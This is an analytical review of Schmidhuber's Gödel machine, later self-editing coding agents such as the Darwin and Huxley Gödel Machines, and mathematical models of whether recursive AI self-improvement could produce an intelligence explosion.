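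Finally, the conclusion is only as reliable as the axioms, which can be consistent but false. If a robot's axioms include the assumption that its battery never runs out, the robot might prove that deleting its recharging routine is useful.

Schmidhuber also considers whether a later rewrite could undo the benefits of the first. He answers that the proof for the first rewrite must already take into account every later rewrite it leads to. Likewise, the machine can change its utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to the current one.

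### Searchers that cannot change

Levin search and M never change their own search procedures, so their slowdowns never shrink. Schmidhuber says these slowdowns are typically far above 10^1000. A Gödel machine could install a faster subroutine for its proof searcher after proving that the change is worth the time it takes, and all later searches would be faster.

M also has to prove that a program is correct and fast on every input, even if the user cares about only one. A Gödel machine needs to prove only what matters for u. Suppose its initial problem solver is AIXItl, which has an enormous setup phase, and the environment gives the maximum reward for pressing a lever. With suitable axioms, a short proof can show that the machine should abandon the setup and press the lever. AIXItl cannot make that decision because its setup procedure is fixed.

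### The wait for the first rewrite

Until it finds its first rewrite, the Gödel machine has the same problem as the methods it is supposed to improve on, because its proof searcher is a form of Levin search.

Suppose that proof techniques are written in a language with 73 equally likely instructions, like the one in Schmidhuber's earlier experiments, and that the computer performs 10^18 operations a second. A technique of 10 instructions gets one step about every 4 seconds. If it needs a million steps, the search takes about 50 days. A technique of 20 instructions gets its first step after about 600 billion years.

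Schmidhuber replies that these constants stop mattering once the machine finds a useful rewrite early in its life. He is right, but the machine may not find one. He ends the paper by asking which theorems a designer should add to the axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them. A practical Gödel machine would therefore need prior knowledge before it could start to improve itself.

### Useful changes that lack a proof

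A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. Some improvements cannot be proved useful from its axioms, and others have proofs too long to find in its lifetime. Schmidhuber accepts both limits, but argues that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either".

This reply is unconvincing for AI design, where people rely on experiments instead of proofs. A defender can answer that a Gödel machine may also run experiments, as long as it first proves that the expected gain exceeds the reward lost by running them. Suppose the machine has 1,000 days left, and testing a change takes one day without reward. According to its axioms, the change has a 5 per cent chance of raising its daily reward by 10 per cent. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.10 × 999, or about five days' reward, so the test is worth losing one day's reward. The test is worth running only if the chance of success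 is above about 1 per cent.

The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends on the 5 per cent figure, which somebody had to put into the axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* similarly objects that all agents that rely on proofs must assume probabilities to prove anything about their environment, so their proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. It adds that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning.

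Schmidhuber points out that standard probability theory is enough to state proofs about an uncertain world. Such proofs are therefore possible, but a real one would also have to trace the effects of a rewrite through the machine's software and hardware.

### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty. Let A be a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any statement. If A proves "if A proves P, then P is true", then A also proves P.

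Suppose a Gödel machine is considering a successor that uses the same axioms, A, and will make its own rewrites. To trust the successor in general, the machine would have to prove that whenever A proves a rewrite useful, the rewrite really is useful. By Löb's theorem, A could then prove every rewrite useful, including harmful ones. The machine can therefore give this kind of guarantee only for rewrites it could already prove useful.

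According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff discussed this problem for a series of agents in 2013, and it became known as the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a self-modifying machine cannot even establish that its present reasoning is sound.

Schmidhuber's paper does not discuss Löb's theorem, but the obstacle that theorem poses matters more in his design because the first proof must cover all later rewrites, which will themselves depend on proofs. However, the target theorem only compares two futures. If a rewrite changes the problem solver but not the proof searcher, both futures contain the same searcher, and the machine may not need to prove that the searcher is sound. The obstacle is probably most serious for rewrites of the searcher and the axioms, which other designs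 do not allow.

There are partial ways around this obstacle. A set of axioms can often prove that a weaker set is sound, so each agent could hand over to a successor with weaker axioms, but a long series of agents would become steadily weaker. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two constructions in which every agent in an infinite series can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The paper also suggests that a machine might have to leave some of its code unmodifiable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle, but none of these proposals amounts to a working Gödel machine.

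### From proofs to tests

Schmidhuber returned to the design in a 2012 paper with Bas Steunebrink. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites that paper but reports that a feasible implementation "remained elusive" until powerful language-model agents arrived. The systems that followed borrow the idea of a self-editing program but don't use proofs.

Schmidhuber and his colleagues had already tried something similar in the 1990s. Their success-story algorithm let a learning program modify itself, periodically checked whether rewards were coming in faster, and undid modifications that had not increased the reward rate. Programs that learned only this way solved a fairly complex task. Schmidhuber considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older method measured past success and did not guarantee that a change was the best available.

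### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied testing to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model together with ordinary software that gives it instructions and tools, such as a file editor. The agent can edit this software, but the language model itself stays fixed. The researchers started with one simple agent and repeated the following steps 80 times:

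1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few working offspring are more likely to be parents, but almost any agent can be chosen.
2. Give another language model a record of a task that the parent failed, and have it propose an improvement.
3. Let the parent make this change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

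With the paper's settings, an agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working offspring is about as likely to become a parent as an agent that solves a fifth of them and has no offspring. The search can therefore return to weak agents whose changes turn out to be useful later.

The researchers used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. They also ran restricted versions of the system. The scores below come from subsets of each benchmark.

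| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Initial agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Many of the changes were practical. For example, the best agent for SWE-bench could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task and choose among them.

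The third row of the table is the most informative about recursion, because there the initial agent wrote all the changes and improved agents never helped to make further improvements. This version still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, while the full system gained 30. The other 11 may be due to agents getting better at modifying agents. Some direct evidence supports this. In the full system, 51 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the initial agent made every change. But the full run on SWE-bench cost more, about $22,000 rather than $10,000, and took about two weeks.

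The improvements did not depend entirely on one language model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the initial agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent. The agent developed on Polyglot gained only slightly more than one percentage point on that benchmark with either model.

The scores should also be treated with some caution because the model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the agents' changes and found no sign of memorised answers. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, double the initial score, and memorised SWE-bench answers would not have helped it there.

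### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent good at coding tasks will also produce good successors. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) found that this is only weakly true. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between the Darwin system's measure of an agent and the best later result among its descendants was 0.29.

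Their own system judges an agent by its whole family, or clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. The score is

tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade.

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 60, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 42 of 60. A is the better coder, but its clade, which includes A itself, passes 40 per cent of the tests, while B's passes 62.5 per cent. The system is therefore more likely to continue from B. The correlation with later results rose to 0.78.

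Wang and colleagues compared three systems, giving each the same initial agent and up to 800 task evaluations. The third was SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, in which the best agent so far makes the next change.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | not completed | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
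| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The saving in computing time is substantial, but the system solved only two more of the 60 SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin system did. A larger run of 8,000 evaluations, using all 500 tasks and the model GPT-5 mini, raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On tasks from a related benchmark that was not used during development, the score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent, so the improvement extended beyond the tasks used in development.

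The initial agent in this larger run already scored higher than the best agent from the Darwin experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of tasks, but it suggests that a newer language model can raise scores as much as a long process of self-modification. Neither system can produce that kind of gain, because both leave the model's weights unchanged.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with perfect knowledge of each clade's potential could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that every modification uses the same amount of resources, and that finding proofs uses none. The last assumption removes the main practical obstacle to a Gödel machine. The real system also only estimates each clade's potential, so the theorem does not show that it is optimal.

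### What testing gains and gives up

Both systems improved their results on tasks of fixed size, within limits on time and cost. Their best agents are fixed programs whose answers a test can check, so they beat universal search by at most a constant factor. The benchmarks count solved tasks, so they don't measure how large the speed-up is. The better agents in the Darwin experiment generally cost more to run, so some of the gain came from more computation.

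A Gödel machine would include that expense in its utility function, along with the resources used by the search, and would need a proof before accepting a change. The newer systems rely on a limited number of noisy tests instead, so the Global Optimality Theorem does not apply to them and they have no guarantee about later rewrites. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure that maintains the archive and chooses parents is also fixed, which is the kind of unchangeable searcher that Schmidhuber criticised in Levin search and M.

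Work from 2026 tries to remove some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a system called Hyperagents that can also edit its procedure for making modifications. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) cites the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators evolve together. Such evaluators could supply the harder tests that a self-improver needs.

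Scores have also risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites 78.3 per cent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot, apparently from the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). That system used a newer language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the difference between its scores and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's does not measure how much better its method of self-improvement is.

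## Whether constant-factor gains can add up to an intelligence explosion

Self-editing coding agents improve by a limited amount in each round. Whether such gains could add up to an intelligence explosion depends on how much total speed-up is possible and how quickly a system can achieve it. The optimality arguments conflate these two questions, because their premise is a limit on the total speed-up but their conclusion is about the pace.

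Suppose a self-improving system has exactly 40 doublings of efficiency left to find. Its software can become 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, times as efficient, and after that no further improvement is possible. The first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, n doublings take 1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1) years:

| Time for each doubling | 10 doublings (a thousandfold gain) | 20 doublings (a millionfold gain) | All 40 doublings |
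|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times the one before | 4.5 years | 4.9 years | 5 years |
| Same as the one before | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1.2 times the one before | 26 years | 187 years | about 7,300 years |

The limit on the total gain is the same in all three cases, but the last doubling takes less than an hour and a half in the first and more than 1,200 years in the third.

Removing the limit would change little. With unlimited doublings, the first system would reach infinite efficiency after five years, which is a singularity in Hutter's sense, but the third would still complete only 16 doublings in its first century. A finite limit therefore determines where growth stops, but neither causes nor prevents an explosion. Where growth stops matters if the limit is low, because a system with only three doublings left can become at most eight times as efficient, however fast it improves.

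The multiplier q may also change. *The AI explosion might never happen*, an online post, quotes an account in which software doublings come faster and faster at first, then slow down as the returns to research get worse. If q is 0.8 for the first 20 doublings and 1.2 for the next 20, all 40 take about eight years.

### What makes doublings faster or slower

An early attempt to calculate the pace came from Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began with the observation that the price of computing power halved about every four years, thanks to the work of a few thousand people. If AI systems as capable as those people joined them and doubled the size of the research community, the price should halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then pay for more AI researchers. He expressed this in two equations:

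dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = a·c

Here c is the size of the research community, including machines, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which starts at 1. R is the yearly spending on AI researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community at the starting price. The constant a is about 0.173, which makes x double every four years when c = 1.

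For any positive R, c becomes infinite after a finite time. Solomonoff put this time at about 4.6 years for R = 1, 11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.5 years for R = 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. He did not believe c would really become infinite, since in science such a result usually means that the equations no longer hold. But he thought research capacity was very likely to grow a hundredfold within 11 years.

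The weak point is the second equation, which assumes that a researcher always adds the same percentage to computing power, however many improvements people have already found. Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find. He cites an economic study that found semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years during that period because companies spent far more on research.

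This evidence is less damaging than it looks. There were about 21 doublings in that period, so each took roughly 14 per cent more research effort than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling would also have doubled the number of researchers that the same number of chips could run. Twice as many researchers can do 14 per cent more work in 57 per cent of the time, if adding researchers doesn't make each one less productive. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) similarly notes that computing power doubled faster than Intel's investment in it. However, chip-making also needs factories, which take time and money to build. Thorstad also reports that most forecasters expect the doublings to end within this decade or think they already have.

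The philosopher Toby Ord combines the two effects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adapting an equation that economists use for technological progress. Let A be the efficiency of AI software that does AI research on a fixed amount of hardware. Then

dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β).

The constant k sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much, and λ is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The multiplier in the table is 0.8 when λ is about 0.32 greater than β, and 1.2 when λ is about 0.26 less than β. In this model, an explosion can happen on fixed computing power if λ is greater than β and enough improvements are available, though Hutter thought such an explosion implausible.

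The disagreement is largely about these two numbers. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI progress will look more linear than exponential because extra agents and computing power bring more friction and repetition, which amounts to a low λ. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second feedback loop, in which higher economic output funds more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

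Such simulations assume that the same equation holds as A grows by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted the growth of the world's population but implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

### Returns on reinvested work

Yudkowsky calls the central quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more thinking a system gains by using its current thinking to improve its hardware or algorithms. He compares it to the multiplication factor k of a nuclear reactor, the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through the fissions it causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

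His argument for a k below 1 is close to the one from computational complexity. If most useful problems require exponentially more computation for each further step in performance, spending work w on self-improvement yields a gain of only log(w). Reinvesting that gain brings the total to log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000,000 and natural logarithms, the first result is about 13.8 and reinvesting it adds only about 0.00001, so self-improvement stops almost at once.

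With k slightly above 1, self-improvement would resemble the growth of the world economy, which has been roughly exponential because people reinvest what they produce. For a k well above 1, Yudkowsky points to human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence did not need exponentially more evolution. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves faster neurons or larger brains, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and software.

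The evidence does not point to a single value of k, as Yudkowsky accepts. In chess, exponentially more computing power gives steady gains on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But the program Deep Rybka 3 scored about 500 points higher than Deep Blue on roughly a fifth of the computing power, so better algorithms improved play without an exponential increase in computing power. The result also depends on the scale used. As Ord points out, Elo is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in Elo mean exponential growth in the odds.

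Yudkowsky's reactor example also shows why k alone does not determine the pace of growth. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without these late neutrons, the same return per generation would have doubled the number every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster, because the generations would have been that much shorter.

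### The time for one round of the loop

Ord's analysis centres on this generation time, the time one round of improvement takes. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to design, build and test its successor before the successor can start work. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite in that period, however fast the gains grow.

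He proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if two conditions hold:

- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … of all the rounds add up to a finite total, so they must shrink towards zero quickly enough.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

A singularity does not require growing gains. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, both conditions hold, because the total time is finite and A grows without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n years, no singularity occurs, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit.

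Whether growth reaches a singularity is a poor test of whether it is explosive, as Ord's two examples show when both start at A = 1. In the first, A becomes infinite after about 100.6 years but has reached only about 400 after 99 years. The second has no singularity, but it is far more explosive for most of a century. A goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048 in the first three rounds, and by the end of the fourth, after just over two years, it is above 10^619.

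Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Changing the software around a language model can take seconds, training a better model takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains soon unless the slower ones also make progress. For example, the coding agents in the previous section could not change the language model they relied on.

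A minimum time per round may delay an explosion only slightly. Suppose that in the 40-doublings example, with a multiplier of 0.8, each round produces one doubling and takes at least a month. The first 12 doublings take about 4.7 years and the other 28 take a month each, for a total of seven years instead of five. This resembles the sequence that Ord finds plausible, in which growth speeds up until the rounds reach their minimum length, continues exponentially, and then levels off near a ceiling.

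### Naam's argument from complexity

In early 2014, the novelist Ramez Naam argued in guest posts for Charlie Stross that computational complexity makes a rapid rise in machine intelligence very unlikely. He pointed out that simulating molecules was still hard, even though a dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take on the order of N² steps for a molecule of size N. If designing intelligence is also an N² problem, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

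This figure seems to come from dividing by the square root of 2 instead of multiplying by it. If the work grows with the square of the intelligence, a first AI with twice the original team's ability could design a second AI √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by Gwern, also points out that the first AI could copy itself to get a successor 100 per cent as intelligent.

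Naam's second post has a better version, based on a reader's spreadsheet. A designer of intelligence 1 can create an AI of intelligence 2, and the difficulty of creating an AI again rises with the square of its intelligence. If each AI gets the same amount of time to design the next, the levels are 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching but never reaching 4.

That ceiling comes from the fixed period. If an AI can work until it has designed one twice as intelligent, each doubling needs four times the work of the last but the designer is twice as able, so the doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 periods, and so on. There is no ceiling, but with a multiplier of 2, the 40 doublings would take about a trillion periods. If the AI's hardware also doubles each time, every doubling takes the same time. Naam's assumption therefore leads to slow growth on fixed hardware and steady exponential growth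 on hardware that expands fast enough. Gwern makes the same objection to the assumption of fixed resources, and thinks resources could increase thousands or millions of times. In this model, a millionfold increase in hardware would allow 20 doublings at the original pace.

Gwern also turns the general argument into a series of premises and rejects each of them:

- *Most tasks that require intelligence belong to hard complexity classes, where only small instances are solvable.* Besides rarely needing an exact answer in the worst case, Gwern replies, an agent can change the problem. Warehouse robots can follow markers on the floor instead of learning to see as well as people do.
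- *The best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than others.* Besides the gains from faster code and special hardware, an agent can add more computers.
- *Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.* In a contest, a small lead can decide everything. An extra 1 per cent a year on investments is worth a fortune. Humans have only about 113 times as many neurons as cats, but have changed the planet far more.
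- *Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.* Advantages accumulate. By their ratings, the chess program Komodo would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.
- *If each AI has small effects, all of them together do too.* People can copy software, so billions of merely human-level systems could transform society without solving any harder problems than people do.

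Gwern's replies to the first two premises are the strongest because they apply directly to AI research. A successor only has to be better, not the best possible, and researchers already buy more computers when progress gets harder. The reply about contests explains why a modest lead over humans could have large effects, but winning contests does not make the next improvement easier to find. The comparison with cats also concerns the consequences of intelligence, not the pace of its growth.

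Naam's argument therefore does not prove that an explosion cannot happen. It is still a reasonable warning that the work needed for each doubling may rise faster than the ability to do it, and Gwern's essay estimates neither rate. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, likewise compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of extraterrestrial civilisations, which multiplies several poorly known factors.

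### How strong the loop is now

METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, wants to know whether AI's contribution to AI research will make capabilities grow faster than before. Its *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, introduces simple models and attributes much of the confusion in this debate to conflicting definitions of recursive self-improvement. The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, so capabilities would take longer to double if the supply of people, money and hardware stopped growing.

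Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude led this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. The company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose the work that Claude leads would otherwise have taken 26 per cent of the total time, and now takes none. The remaining 74 per cent still takes as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half the time. Eliminating 90 per cent would make research at most ten times as fast, so the pace could change little for a long while and then rise steeply. The real figure could be higher than 1.35, because Claude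 also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because people have to check what it does.

Rapid progress alone is poor evidence of a strong loop. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability was already falling by a factor of perhaps three to six a year when people did nearly all the research. Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training, because these would indicate the loop's strength more directly.

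A feedback loop too weak to cause runaway growth could still have large effects. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation with a feedback strength of 0.7, while runaway growth requires a strength above 1. In this calculation, the first year after full automation of AI research brings 3.5 years' worth of progress with no additional computing power. Ord makes a similar point about a constant tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the growth curve.

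### Why no asymptotic theorem can settle the pace

Levin search can run a self-improver to completion within a fixed multiple of the self-improver's total time, including the time it spends on improvements. The three cases in the 40-doublings example differ only in how long each improvement takes. The theorem holds for all three and gives no reason to expect one set of times over another. On large enough instances, the total time spent on improvements becomes negligible compared with the time the final program needs, so the asymptotic comparison leaves out how long the improvements take, which is the quantity in dispute. The efficiency gain never exceeds 2^40, so it is O(1) in all three cases, whether the last doubling comes after 5 years or 7,300.

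Ord's theorem concerns pace, but it also classifies processes by their behaviour in the limit. A finite record cannot show which class a process belongs to unless one assumes that a particular equation will continue to hold. For example, if monthly growth rises from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, growth is faster than exponential, but it would not reach infinity in finite time if the pattern continued.

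Measurements of λ and β could narrow the range of possible rates, but they would have to be precise. The 40 doublings take about 22 years if λ is 0.05 above β, and about 85 years if it is 0.05 below.
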